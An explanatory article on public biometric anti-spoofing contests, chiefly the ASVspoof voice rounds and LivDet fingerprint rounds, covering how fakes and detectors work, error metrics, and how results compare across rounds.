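# What biometric anti-spoofing contests reveal about attack and defense in AI security

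## Biometric spoofing and how the contests work

Biometric verification checks a claimed identity against a trait of the person's body or behaviour, such as a voice, fingerprint, iris or face. The person enrols once, and the system keeps a reference from that sample. At each later attempt, software compares a new sample with the reference and accepts the claim if the two are similar enough. Banks verify callers by voice this way, and phones unlock with a fingerprint or face.

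Spoofing means getting past a biometric check with a fake or replayed sample. Biometric standards call this a presentation attack, and they call a sample from the living person in front of the sensor bona fide, or genuine. Verification software is poorly suited to catching spoofs because it measures how closely a sample resembles the real person's, and a good fake resembles it closely. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment, with only 20 speakers, in which a voice verification system accepted no human impostors but more than 70% of synthetic imitations. In 1998, D. Willis and M. Lee fooled four of six fingerprint readers with fake fingers, according to *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series* (Ghiani, Yambay and colleagues, 2016).

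The usual defense against spoofing is a second program, called a detector (or a countermeasure in voice research), which scores how likely each sample is to be genuine. Since 2009 researchers have run public contests that measure how well detectors work, usually on fakes the entrants have never seen. Companies that operate large AI models now depend on classifiers that do a similar job, screening what users type and what the model answers. They too have to judge these classifiers by tests written before the real attackers turn up. The biometric contests are a long public record of such tests.

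### How people fake a biometric sample

*ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) lists four ways to fake a voice. A mimic can imitate the target. An attacker can record the target and play the recording back, which takes a phone and no expertise. Speech synthesis, or text-to-speech, turns typed text into speech in the target's voice. Voice conversion makes another person's speech sound like the target while keeping the words.

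Most speech synthesis and voice conversion systems have two main components: an acoustic model, which works out how the speech should sound from moment to moment, and a waveform generator, which turns that description into audio. A new attack may replace one or both components, and the contest organisers later used this difference to sort attacks by how unfamiliar they were. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports that current tools need only a few seconds of the victim's speech and that listeners can no longer tell the best results from real recordings.

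The voice contests cover three of the four methods, but not mimicry. Studies disagree about how often impersonators fool verification software. A mimic is also a live person, so their speech carries no trace of a loudspeaker or synthesiser for a detector to find. When Sahidullah and colleagues surveyed the field, nobody had collected imitated speech on a large scale.

Attacks also differ in how they reach the system. In physical access, the attacker plays sound to a microphone that the defender controls, such as one on a warehouse door. In logical access, the attacker sends audio directly over the line, as in a call to a telephone bank, so the fake avoids the distortion that a room and a microphone would add. A deepfake, as voice researchers use the word, doesn't need a verification system to target. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for forged speech meant to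 fool human listeners, for instance to ruin somebody's reputation.

Fake fingers are casts. In the cooperative method, the owner presses a finger into a soft material to make a mould for copies in gelatin, silicone, latex or similar materials. In the non-cooperative method, the forger works from a mark the owner left on a surface. Ghiani and colleagues note that few people will hand over a mould of their own finger, but copies made from left-behind marks lose detail and are easier to recognise as fakes.

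Typical iris fakes are a printed photograph of the eye, an image on a screen and a contact lens with a printed pattern. Attackers have more options for faces, and may use a photo or a video on a tablet, a paper or silicone mask, or a deepfake video fed to the software in place of the camera picture.

### What a detector does

Detectors rely on side effects of the forgery. Sweat tends to make a live finger's print look patchy, while cast material can leave grains in the valleys between the ridges. Replayed speech has passed through an extra microphone and loudspeaker, and often picks up room echo twice. Some older speech synthesisers produced overly smooth pitch curves. Manufacturers can add hardware that detects signs of life directly, but most of the contests test software that works from the ordinary image or recording.

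Sahidullah and colleagues set the task out as a choice between two hypotheses: H0, that the speech is natural, and H1, that somebody made it with an attack method. The software first reduces a recording to a list of acoustic features, X. The developer has trained one statistical model, λ0, on genuine speech and another, λ1, on spoofed speech. The score is

Λ(X) = log p(X | λ0) − log p(X | λ1)

which is above zero when the recording is more probable under the genuine model than under the spoof model. If the score reaches a threshold θ, the system accepts the sample; otherwise it rejects it. Newer detectors mostly replace the two models with a neural network that produces the score directly. The convention stays the same: higher means more likely genuine.

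One weakness of the formula is that λ1 describes the fakes in the training data, which may not resemble other fakes. A new kind of fake may fit neither model well, and the sign of its score is then partly a matter of chance.

### Two errors and one threshold

A detector can err by rejecting a genuine sample or accepting a spoof. Biometric standards call the share of genuine samples rejected BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) and the share of spoofs accepted APCER (attack presentation classification error rate). The voice contests use the terms "miss" and "false alarm". Because their detectors look for genuine speech, a miss is a genuine speaker rejected and a false alarm is a spoof accepted. This is likely to confuse people from computer security, where a miss is normally an attack that got through.

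The two errors trade against each other through the threshold. Suppose (all the numbers are invented) that a detector scores 1,000 genuine and 1,000 spoofed samples on a scale from 0 to 100, with these results:

| Accept if the score is at least | Genuine samples rejected | Spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 (1%) | 150 (15%) |
| 55 | 40 (4%) | 40 (4%) |
| 70 | 130 (13%) | 8 (0.8%) |

A strict threshold keeps out nearly all spoofs but also rejects many genuine customers, and a lax one does the opposite. At a threshold of 55, the rates of accepted spoofs and rejected customers are both 4%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). The EER was a natural measure for a contest because it gives each detector a single score, where lower is better, and doesn't require choosing a threshold.

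The EER also leaves out some of the problems a bank would face. The threshold of 55 came from labelled results, which a bank doesn't have when it takes a call. Genuine and spoofed samples also don't arrive in equal numbers. If the bank takes 10,000 genuine calls and 10 spoofed ones, a detector at its 4% EER turns away about 400 customers to stop nine or ten attacks. Delgado, Evans and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in the contest rules, *ASVspoof 2021*, that international standards now deprecate the EER, but the contest still used it for one of its three tasks. Later rounds moved to detection cost, a weighted sum of the two errors, and began to check calibration, meaning whether a threshold set in advance still works on new data.

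### Why the contests began

Before the contests, each laboratory made its own fakes and tested its own detector on them. Sahidullah and colleagues report that early voice studies mostly used in-house recordings with a small number of attacks, and that a detector developed that way may not generalise to different or unseen attacks. Other groups could not check the results because there were few public data sets and no agreed procedure. The organisers of the fingerprint contests also complained that collections were home-made, unpublished and very small.

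A good result under those conditions means little. If the same people choose the fakes for training and testing, the detector can succeed by learning the quirks of a single synthesiser or brand of silicone, which a real attacker may not use. *STC Anti-spoofing Systems for the ASVspoof 2015 Challenge* (2015), a paper by a team that entered the first voice contest, says the contest was created because most detectors depended on training data for a specific type of attack, while defenders in practice usually do not know which attack is coming.

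The first voice contest, in 2015, tested entrants on unseen attacks. Its training data contained five attacks, and its test data contained those five and five more. The fingerprint contest began in 2009 and withheld its test data so that entrants could not score their own systems, but it was 2015 before the test set included materials deliberately kept out of the training set.

These are the main series:

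| Series | Sample | Years | Organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof | Voice | 2015, 2017, 2019, 2021, 2024 | A consortium that includes the National Institute of Informatics (Japan), EURECOM and Inria (France) and the University of Eastern Finland |
| LivDet | Fingerprint | Every two years since 2009 | University of Cagliari and Clarkson University, with Hochschule Darmstadt in 2025 |
| LivDet-Iris | Iris | Since 2013, every two or three years | Clarkson University, University of Notre Dame, Warsaw University of Technology and others |
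| Competition on Counter Measures to 2-D Facial Spoofing Attacks | Face | 2011, 2013 | Idiap Research Institute (Switzerland) |
| LivDet-Face | Face | From 2021 | Clarkson University and partners |
| Face anti-spoofing challenges at computer-vision conferences | Face | From 2019 | Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, ChaLearn and partners |

ASVspoof stands for automatic speaker verification spoofing, and LivDet for liveness detection. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) covers the fingerprint rounds up to 2021. The 2025 round was the ninth, according to *LivDet 2025*, an announcement on the news site Biometric Update. Other voice contests include the Audio Deep Synthesis Detection challenges.

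### Making the attacks

The 2019 voice contest is a useful example because its organisers documented it closely. For the logical-access part, which covered synthetic and converted speech, they began with recordings of 107 English speakers in a room that suppresses echo. They assigned each speaker to only one of three groups, for training, development or evaluation. They then assembled 17 systems that used speech synthesis, voice conversion or both, and designated six as known and 11 as unknown. The known attacks supplied all the fakes in the training and development data. The evaluation data, which decided the ranking, contained two of the known attacks and all 11 unknown ones.

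The "unknown" attacks were not all equally new. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) later sorted the evaluation attacks by their components. Known attacks were identical to ones in the training data. Varied attacks shared either the acoustic model or the waveform generator with a training attack. In wholly unknown attacks, both components were new. This distinction lets the organisers ask how much novelty it takes to defeat a detector, not just whether the detector copes with novelty.

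For other samples, organisers have to decide what counts as new. The 2015 fingerprint contest used new materials. Casts in liquid Ecoflex (a silicone rubber) and another two-part rubber appeared only in the test data for three of the readers, and casts in a further rubber and a novel gelatin appeared only in the test data for the fourth. For replayed speech, the room and the equipment are new. The 2019 organisers simulated rooms and loudspeakers in the same broad categories throughout, such as small or large and good or poor, but drew different specific ones for evaluation. This is much milder novelty than an unfamiliar synthesiser, so "unseen attack" results from different contests should not be treated as equivalent.

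ASVspoof 5, the 2024 round, went furthest in using different attacks for training, development and evaluation. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) report in *ASVspoof 5* that the training data had eight attacks, the development data a different eight, and the evaluation data another 16. In 2019, teams had tuned their detectors on attacks already in the training data. In 2024 they tuned on unfamiliar attacks, as they would face in the evaluation. Volunteers from outside laboratories made the fakes, and those who made the development and evaluation attacks could first test them on stand-in detectors and adjust them. This was a step towards an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack in response to the defense.

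### What entrants get, and what they may use

Entrants in 2019 received 2,580 genuine and 22,800 spoofed training recordings, all labelled, and a development set of about the same size for tuning. The organisers also gave them two working detectors as baselines to beat. The organisers withheld a description of the attacks until the contest was over, reasoning that defenders in practice never know the nature of an attack in advance.

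Until 2021, entrants in the voice contests could train only on speech that the organisers supplied, though they could add noise or simulated room echo to it. This rule, now called the closed condition, makes the comparison fair because a better score reflects a better method rather than a bigger collection of recordings.

Barring outside training data became less realistic as detectors changed. By the early 2020s the strongest ones used pre-trained speech models, which are large networks trained on ordinary speech and then adapted to detect spoofs. ASVspoof 5 therefore added an open condition that allowed outside data and pre-trained models, as long as these shared no speakers or utterances with the evaluation data. The organisers drew their genuine speech from a large collection of volunteer readings, and several popular models had been trained on readings by the same people. The organisers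 removed the speakers who also appeared in LibriSpeech, a widely used collection, so that models trained on it could compete. Models trained on Libri-Light, a larger related collection, were still not allowed because the overlap remained.

The 2025 fingerprint contest provided no official training data. According to the University of Cagliari, entrants had to choose their own from existing data sets and declare which ones they used.

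### Scoring, ranking and release

In the voice contests, entrants download the evaluation recordings without labels, run their detectors on their own computers and send back one score per recording. The logical-access part of the 2019 contest had 7,355 genuine and 63,882 spoofed recordings. Each score had to depend on that recording alone, so teams could not adapt their detectors to the test set as a whole. This rule is reasonable because a bank has to decide about each caller without waiting for later calls.

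The fingerprint contests accept software or complete readers. The organisers test readers by hand. In 2011 they made 500 attempts with the live fingers of 50 people and 750 with casts in five materials. A reader had to score each attempt from 0 to 100, and the threshold was 50 for everybody, so these entrants did have to commit to a threshold beforehand. Failing to read a live finger counted as an error, but failing to read a cast counted as a success, because an attacker whose fake produces no reading does not get in. Cagliari and Clarkson never competed themselves.

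Contests that make teams submit their software are stricter, because the organisers keep the test data. Teams in the voice contests have the test recordings on their own machines, and only the rules prevent them from exploiting the data.

Since 2021 the voice contests have run in two phases. In the progress phase, teams can submit scores repeatedly and see their results on part of the data, called the progress set, on a live, anonymous leaderboard. In the evaluation phase, each team makes a single submission, which decides the ranking. Entrants have labels for the development data and can study every mistake, but for the progress set they see only their overall result. With unlimited attempts, a team could still use those results to tune its detector to the test recordings without learning anything about spoofs in general. The organisers therefore capped submissions, at three a day in 2021,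 and made the progress set small, with about 59,000 recordings in the deepfake task compared with about 534,000 in the evaluation set. They also included three of the six ways of transmitting speech over telephone or internet lines only in the evaluation set.

Organisers sometimes hide recordings in the test data to check what the detectors rely on. Entrants do not know about these recordings and are not ranked on them, so they have no reason to prepare for them. The 2019 test data contained real replay recordings from three sites among the simulated ones that determined the ranking. In 2021 the organisers included recordings with the silences cut out, because earlier studies suggested that some detectors relied on the pauses rather than the speech.

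At the end, the organisers compute the errors and publish a ranked table. The voice rankings are anonymous, and each team learned privately which identifier was its own (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *ASVspoof 2019*). Anonymity presumably makes it easier for companies to take part, but outsiders cannot always tell whose detector failed. Teams then describe their methods at a workshop or conference session, and the organisers release the labels and the data.

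Releasing a contest's test data lets other researchers repeat the test years later, but it also lets anyone train on the data, so it can no longer serve as an unseen test. The 2021 voice contest faced this problem because its logical-access part reused the 13 attacks from the 2019 evaluation data, with telephone transmission added. The rules barred entrants from using the 2019 evaluation data, and because teams trained their detectors on their own machines, compliance rested largely on trust. The fingerprint organisers released the data sets from their early software contests, but for 2025 the University of Cagliari announced that it would not share the data in any form.

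## Voice contests from 2015 to 2026, round by round

The organisers of the ASVspoof contests changed the attacks, recordings and scoring nearly every time, often to make the contest harder, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions of its round. The winners' equal error rates were 1.2% in 2015, 6.7% in 2017, 0.2% for one task in 2019 and 24% for one task in 2021. These swings came from the changes to the contest, not from detectors improving and then collapsing.

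### 2015: synthetic and converted speech

The first round covered speech synthesis and voice conversion, using clean recordings with no background noise or telephone transmission. Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015) explain in *ASVspoof 2015* that they chose the five known attacks because these were among the easiest to build. Three were voice converters, and the other two were versions of the same speech synthesiser, one adapted to the victim's voice with 20 sentences and the other with 40. The five withheld attacks were four more voice converters and MaryTTS, an open-source synthesiser that joins pieces of recorded speech.

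These attacks were a threat to verification software. The organisers tested them on a system with an EER of 0.42% against ordinary impostors, and its average EER rose to 29.30%. MaryTTS alone raised it to 45.79%, which is close to guessing.

Twenty-eight teams from 16 countries asked for the data, and 16 sent in scores. The organisers computed a separate EER for each of the ten attacks and ranked the teams by the average. The winner averaged 1.21%, with 0.41% on the known attacks and 2.01% on the withheld ones. Every team did worse on the withheld attacks, one of which raised some detectors' error to nearly 50%. The fourth-place team had the lowest error on the known attacks, 0.003%, but 5.23% on the withheld ones.

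The organisers did not supply a baseline detector in 2015, so it is hard to say how much of the winner's 1.21% reflects a good detector and how much reflects easy data. Wu and colleagues cautioned that eight of the ten attacks used the same waveform generator, STRAIGHT, and that the data contained no noise or replayed speech.

### 2017: replayed recordings

In 2017 the organisers switched to replay attacks, which anyone with a phone can carry out and which they expected to be the most common in practice. The genuine speech came from RedDots, a collection of short phrases that volunteers, mostly speaker-verification researchers, had recorded on Android phones. Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues assumed in *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge* that the attacker already has a digital copy of the victim's recording, plays it through a loudspeaker and records the result on a second device.

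The training data contained replays from 3 combinations of room, loudspeaker and microphone, the development data had 10, and the evaluation data had 110. Two of the five sites that made the evaluation replays had not contributed to the training or development data. At the other three, different people made the new replays with different devices in different rooms.

This was the first round with a baseline, a detector that the organisers gave every team at the start. It was of the older, two-model type and used acoustic features called constant-Q cepstral coefficients (CQCC). It had an EER of 24.77% when trained on the training and development data together. Of the 49 teams, 20 beat it. The winner reached 6.73% and the runner-up 12.34%, but the average entry, at about 26%, was slightly worse than the baseline.

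Kinnunen and colleagues concluded that replay was "seemingly more difficult" to detect than synthesis or conversion. Their caution was justified, because the 2017 recordings were noisier and more varied than the 2015 ones, and the organisers had also changed the score. In 2015 they calculated a separate EER for each attack, in effect giving each its own threshold, whereas in 2017 they pooled all the replays under one threshold. The organisers also found anomalies in the data after the contest and released a corrected version, so results on the 2017 data from later papers may not match the original ranking.

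### 2019: neural speech and simulated rooms

The 2019 round was the first to include all three of synthesis, conversion and replay, and it ranked logical and physical access separately. By then neural networks could generate speech waveforms directly. The organisers used the neural systems Tacotron 2 and WaveNet in some of the attacks, and judged that listeners could not tell the best fakes from real speech.

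The 2017 replay recordings varied in so many ways at once that nobody could isolate the effect of a single factor. In 2019 the organisers instead simulated the rooms, distances and loudspeakers on a computer, so they could fully control each one. The simulations were less realistic, and detectors that did well on them did much worse on the real replays hidden in the test data.

Todisco and colleagues reported that 63 teams took part, but the organisers' later journal article gives the number as 62. The two baselines were the CQCC detector and a similar one with different acoustic features. On synthetic and converted speech, the better baseline had an EER of 8.09%, and 27 of 48 teams beat it. On simulated replay, the better baseline had an EER of 11.04%, and 32 of 50 teams beat it.

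On synthetic and converted speech, the best entry had an EER of 0.22%. The runner-up had 1.86%, and only seven of the 48 teams got below 5%. The winner combined seven neural networks. Teams also had to submit a single detector, and the top-ranked one had an EER of 5.06%. On simulated replay, the best entry had 0.39% and nine teams got below 2%. The best single detector had 0.52%, nearly as good as the winning combination. Todisco and colleagues suggest that simulated replays vary less than synthesisers do, so a second detector adds less.

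### 2021: telephone lines, real rooms and deepfakes

The organisers released no new training data for 2021, so teams had to train on the clean or simulated recordings from 2019 and were then tested on recordings with the flaws of real use. Fifty-four teams entered at least one of the three tasks.

The telephone task reused the 13 attacks of the 2019 evaluation. The organisers sent genuine and spoofed speech over internet telephone connections, some of them from France to Italy or Singapore. In one condition, they sent it from a mobile phone over the public telephone network in Spain. They also kept one set of recordings untransmitted for reference. The best entry had an EER of 1.32%, compared with 9.26% for the best baseline. Most detectors were only slightly less accurate on transmitted speech, and Liu and colleagues found that the length of the route made hardly any difference.

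The replay task went back to real spaces, with 18 microphones recording at the same time in each of nine rooms. The "genuine" speech came from recordings of people played over a high-quality loudspeaker, a choice the organisers later listed among the things to improve. A detector therefore had to separate speech played once over a good loudspeaker from speech that an attacker had recorded and played again. The best entry had an EER of 24.25%, against 38.07% for the best baseline.

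The new deepfake task used test recordings compressed in formats common on social media, such as mp3. The fakes came from more than 100 systems, many of them entries in the 2018 and 2020 voice conversion contests. During the six-week progress phase, the best EER on the leaderboard fell from 11.6% to 0.10%. In the evaluation phase, the best entry had an EER of 15.64% and the best baseline 22.38%. The largest cause of the higher error was that detectors tended to score genuine speech as fake when it came from collections the teams had never trained on.

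The organisers' first summary called the 2021 results "extremely encouraging", which is fair for the telephone task but generous for the other two. The later journal article was more reserved and reported that deepfake detectors failed to generalise from one source of speech to another.

### ASVspoof 5: crowdsourced speech and two sets of rules

The 2024 round, ASVspoof 5, replaced the studio recordings of about 100 speakers with audiobook readings by nearly 2,000 volunteers, who used their own microphones in their own rooms. The test data contained 138,688 genuine and 542,086 spoofed recordings. The organisers compressed some of the recordings with ordinary audio formats and some with Encodec, a neural network that compresses sound.

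None of the 16 evaluation attacks appeared in the training or development data, but some were based on earlier systems. Going by the list of attacks that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, seven were modified versions of systems in the development data, for instance the same synthesiser with a different waveform generator. One was MaryTTS, which the 2015 contest had also used. The organisers also passed seven of the attacks through filters designed to mislead the detector or the verification system, the first adversarial attacks in the series.

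Fifty-three teams entered, according to the organisers' 2026 overview (their 2024 summary has 54). As before, the main track tested detectors on their own. In its closed condition, the best entry had an EER of 8.61%. The two baselines, neural networks named AASIST and RawNet2 that had been competitive on earlier rounds' data, had EERs of 29.12% and 36.04%. In the open condition, where most of the leading teams used pre-trained speech models, the best entry had an EER of 2.59%. One team apparently entered the same detector in both conditions. Its EER was 9.18% each time, which ranked second in the closed condition and 26th in the open one.

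A second track asked for a complete verification system, which should accept only genuine speech from the right person. The organisers used an error score that counts three errors: rejecting the right person, accepting another live speaker and accepting a spoof. A verification system with no spoofing defense scored 0.69, and the best baseline scored 0.57. The best entries scored 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.08 in the open condition. Fewer teams entered this track, probably because building both speaker verification and a spoofing defense takes more work.

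Neural compression also made it harder to define a fake. Encodec rebuilds speech with a neural network and leaves traces like those of a synthesiser. ASVspoof 5 still counted a real person's compressed speech as genuine, because no synthesis or conversion system had produced it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some entrants questioned this definition, and expect it will have to change as more ordinary audio passes through neural networks.

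### The series in one table

The error figures are equal error rates on the final evaluation data. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the proportion of the baseline's error that the best entry removed.

| Round and task | Teams | New to the detectors in the test data | Best baseline | Best entry | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, synthetic and converted speech | 16 | 5 of 10 attacks | None | 1.21% (average over attacks) | – |
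| 2017, replay | 49 | 110 combinations of room and devices | 24.77% | 6.73% | 73% |
| 2019, synthetic and converted speech | 48 | 11 of 13 attacks | 8.09% | 0.22% | 97% |
| 2019, simulated replay | 50 | Specific rooms and loudspeakers | 11.04% | 0.39% | 96% |
| 2021, telephone | 54 over the three tasks | Telephone transmission; 11 of 13 attacks | 9.26% | 1.32% | 86% |
| 2021, real replay | | Real rooms and devices | 38.07% | 24.25% | 36% |
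| 2021, deepfake | | Compression, two sources of speech, most of 100+ attacks | 22.38% | 15.64% | 30% |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024), closed | 53 over both tracks | All 16 attacks; compression | 29.12% | 8.61% | 70% |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024), open | | All 16 attacks; compression | None under these rules | 2.59% | – |

### Why error rates from different rounds do not compare

The scores in the "best entry" column depend heavily on each round's data, so they don't show that detectors peaked in 2019. The organisers entered a CQCC detector as a baseline in three successive rounds, retraining it each time and adjusting a few settings. Its EER was 24.77% on the 2017 replays, 9.57% on the synthetic speech of 2019 and 11.04% on that year's simulated replays. In 2021 it was 15.62% on the telephone task, 25.56% on deepfakes and 38.07% on real replays. Because the design stayed essentially the same, these differences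 came from the data, which affected the entrants' scores too.

RawNet2 shows the same pattern. It was one of the better baselines in 2021, with an equal error rate of 9.50% on the telephone task, but its error rate on ASVspoof 5 three years later was 36.04%.

The difficulty of a test set also depends on what the detectors trained on. After ASVspoof 5, the organisers asked some of the leading open-condition teams to run their detectors on samples of older contest data, and four agreed. Their EERs on the 2015 data were 10.4% to 12.3%, though the 2015 winner had averaged 1.21% with much simpler technology. On a sample of ASVspoof 5 itself, their EERs were 3.3% to 4.3%. Unlike the 2024 teams, the 2015 teams had trained on recordings from the same source as their test data, so the 2015 winner's lower error rate does not show that its detector was better. The comparison is also rough, since the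 2015 figure is an average over attacks and the new ones are pooled.

The scoring changed as well. From 2019 the organisers ranked most tasks by a detection cost, keeping the EER as a secondary figure. In its simplest form the cost is

cost = β × (share of genuine samples rejected) + (share of spoofs accepted)

at whichever threshold makes it lowest. The weight β says how much worse it is to reject a genuine speaker than to accept a spoof. In 2019 it depended partly on how well the attacks fooled the organisers' own verification system, on the reasoning that a spoof which the system would reject anyway does little harm. For the main track of ASVspoof 5 the organisers fixed β in advance. They assumed that rejecting a genuine speaker costs 1, that accepting a spoof costs 10 and that 5% of samples are spoofs, so

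β = (1 / 10) × (0.95 / 0.05) = 1.9

A cost of 0.24 in 2024 therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a cost of 0.24 in 2019. An entry's cost can also change within one round. In the first published 2019 results, the winner on synthetic speech had a cost of 0.0069. Nautsch and colleagues' journal article used a revised formula that also counts the verification system's own mistakes. Under that formula the same entry, with the same scores and the same EER of 0.22%, had a cost of 0.0692, and a perfect detector would have had 0.0627.

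The 2019 synthetic speech task and the 2021 telephone task allow the closest thing to a fair comparison between rounds, because they used the same attacks and training data and differed mainly in the telephone line. The winning EER rose from 0.22% to 1.32%, and the runner-up's from 1.86% to 2.77%. These increases look modest, but the 2021 teams had two more years to study these recordings, so telephone transmission could raise the error of an unchanged detector by more.

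### What the margin over a baseline can and cannot show

Nautsch and colleagues say they judge progress by how far entrants improve on the baselines of the same round, because the data, rules and metrics kept changing. This is sensible because each baseline is tested on the same recordings and scored the same way as the entrants, so its error also falls if the data are unusually easy.

Where the genuine speech in the test resembled the genuine speech in training, the best entry removed between 70% and 97% of the baseline's error. In 2021, it removed about a third on the real replay and deepfake tasks, which both paired new recording conditions with old training data. The error rates alone would suggest a similar result for real replay, but they would not show that entrants gained even less over the baseline on the deepfake task, which had a lower EER.

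The margin is also an imperfect measure, mainly because the baselines got stronger. Those of 2017 and 2019 were simple statistical models. By 2021 the organisers had added two neural networks, and for ASVspoof 5 they used only neural networks that had recently been among the best available. Removing 70% of AASIST's error in 2024 is therefore probably a greater achievement than removing 73% of the CQCC detector's in 2017. The margin also depends on how the organisers train a baseline, which is somewhat arbitrary. When trained on the 2017 training data alone, the CQCC detector had an EER of 30.60%, which would raise the winner's margin from 73% to 78%.

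Winners are also the luckiest and most determined of several dozen teams. In 2019 the winner on synthetic speech removed 97% of the baseline's error and the runner-up removed 77%. In 2017 the winner removed 73% and the runner-up 50%. Second- or third-place results are probably a better guide to what a competent team could achieve. Even a large improvement over the baseline doesn't show that the remaining error is small enough for use. The closed-condition winner of ASVspoof 5 did far better than the baseline but still rejected about one in twelve genuine recordings.

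The open condition has no baseline of its own. Its 2.59% is 91% below the closed baseline's 29.12%, but that margin combines the benefits of a better detector and much more training speech.

### Other voice contests

Another voice contest, the Audio Deep Synthesis Detection challenge (ADD), began in 2022 alongside ASVspoof. The first ADD concentrated on low-quality audio and on partial fakes, in which the forger replaces only a word or a short stretch of a genuine recording, for example by changing "won" to "lost" in a politician's sentence. ADD also ran rounds in which some teams made fakes for others to detect. Liu and colleagues describe the detectors in the 2022 contest as fragile, especially on partial fakes. A second ADD contest followed in 2023.

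The ADD data can also be used to test detectors trained on ASVspoof data. For their 2026 overview, Wang and colleagues trained a detector built on a pre-trained speech model, using seven combinations of the ASVspoof 2015, 2019 and 5 training data. Its EER was never below 24% on the test data from the first track of ADD 2022 but was as low as 5.92% on another ADD 2022 test set, so results vary widely even within a single contest.

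The spoofing-aware speaker verification challenge (SASV 2022) used the same speech as ASVspoof 2019, but let entrants redesign the verification system along with the detector. Its organisers concluded that both parts needed to improve, and that teams would need larger labelled collections of speech to train them together. ASVspoof 5 adopted the idea for its second track, where one of the baselines came from SASV.

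In 2025 researchers held the Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) challenge, another contest in detecting synthetic speech. That year's Interspeech conference had a special session on source tracing, the related problem of working out which tool or type of model produced a fake. Source tracing could help investigators link fakes from a common origin, and it requires a detector to do more than classify speech as genuine or spoofed.

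In their 2026 overview, the ASVspoof organisers say that future rounds need more languages, speakers and recording conditions. All five rounds used English, and ASVspoof 5 used a variety of microphones but consisted of people reading books aloud. The organisers are also considering ranking teams by measures that depend on calibration. The open-condition winner of 2024 would have lost its place under such a ranking, because its scores were useless at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance.

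## Fingerprint, iris and face contests, round by round

The fingerprint and iris contests already use the kind of scoring that the voice organisers are considering. Their organisers set the threshold at the middle of the scoring scale, announce it before the test, and publish the two error rates separately. The results therefore show which error rate rose when the organisers introduced something new. It was usually the share of spoofs accepted.

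### Fingerprints from 2009 to 2019

LivDet, the fingerprint contest, grew from four entries in 2009 to 23 in 2021. Micheletto and colleagues averaged the errors of the three best entries in each round:

| Round | Entries | Fakes in the test data | Genuine prints rejected | Spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4 | Same materials as in training | 22.03% | 12.47% |
| 2011 | 3 | Same materials | 23.52% | 26.97% |
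| 2013 | 11 | Same materials; some casts from marks left on a surface | 6.26% | 21.55% |
| 2015 | 12 | Some new materials | 5.94% | 6.89% |
| 2017 | 17 | All new materials | 4.99% | 4.97% |
| 2019 | 12 | All new materials, including mixtures | 4.15% | 4.75% |
| 2021 | 23 | All new materials; casts from marks on phone screens | 1.10% | 27.02% |

In the first two rounds, even the best entries rejected more than a fifth of genuine fingers. The 2013 average for spoofs has a standard deviation of 37 points, which suggests that one of the three entries did very badly and the other two did well. For two of the four scanners that year, the organisers made casts from marks that volunteers had left on a surface. Detectors caught these much more easily than the cooperative casts used with the same scanners in 2011.

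The error on spoofs fell to 6.89% in 2015, the first round in which the organisers kept some materials out of the training data. The winner used a convolutional neural network, which learns which image features to use, and by 2019 neural networks were the most common kind of entry. Micheletto and colleagues argue that the figures understate the improvement because the test had become harder.

The 2017 figure overstates how well the detectors worked. The training fakes were made of wood glue, Ecoflex and Body Double (two silicone rubbers), and the test fakes were gelatine, latex and liquid Ecoflex, so every test material was new. But some volunteers' fingers appeared in both the training and test data, and an inexperienced forger made some of the test fakes, both of which made detection easier. Liquid Ecoflex was very easy to detect in 2017 but about as hard as the other materials in 2019,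 when neither advantage was present.

The 2019 result is stronger evidence, since the error stayed below 5% without that help. But the new materials were related to some in the training data. For one scanner, according to *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), the training data contained 1,000 genuine prints and 400 casts each in wood glue, Ecoflex and Body Double. The test casts were made of liquid Ecoflex and two mixtures, one of which the organisers classed as a glue.

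LivDet also tests complete readers. In 2011 a reader from the German company Dermalog accepted only 0.8% of spoofs but rejected 42.5% of genuine fingers. In 2013 an anonymous reader accepted no spoofs and rejected 1.4% of genuine fingers. In 2015 the only reader entered accepted 6.29% of all spoofs but 28% of those made of play-doh. The best of the nine readers in the 2017 detection test, again from Dermalog, accepted 1.62% of all spoofs but 10% of those made of play-doh.

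### Fingerprints in 2021: phone screens and missing glue

In 2021 the organisers added fakes made from the fingerprints people leave on their phone screens. Casula, Micheletto and colleagues (2021), in *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition*, call the method ScreenSpoof. The forger photographs the print and makes a mould from the picture, so the victim doesn't have to cooperate or even know. The entrants' training data contained only casts made with the person's cooperation, in latex and one silicone rubber. The test data contained both kinds of fake, captured on one Green Bit and one Dermalog scanner.

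These are the shares of spoofs accepted by four of the ten entries in the main challenge:

| Entry | Green Bit, cooperative | Green Bit, phone screen | Dermalog, cooperative | Dermalog, phone screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermalog, "DanC1" (extra training data) | 25.42% | 3.28% | 0.28% | 31.60% |
| Dermalog, "CanC1" (extra training data) | 29.98% | 25.00% | 0.18% | 59.06% |
| University of Naples, "ALD_C" | 31.82% | 83.28% | 4.74% | 60.09% |
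| Hallym University | 39.17% | 75.95% | 7.74% | 26.56% |

All four rejected less than 2% of genuine prints. The Naples entry was the best of those trained only on the supplied data, but it still accepted most of the phone-screen fakes. Dermalog's entries did better, but they had extra training data, and the company also made one of the scanners.

Phone-screen fakes explain only part of the 2021 jump. Micheletto and colleagues report that the three best entries accepted 17.13% of the cooperative casts, more than three times the 2019 figure. If the two kinds of fake count equally in the overall 27.02%, they accepted about 37% of the phone-screen fakes.

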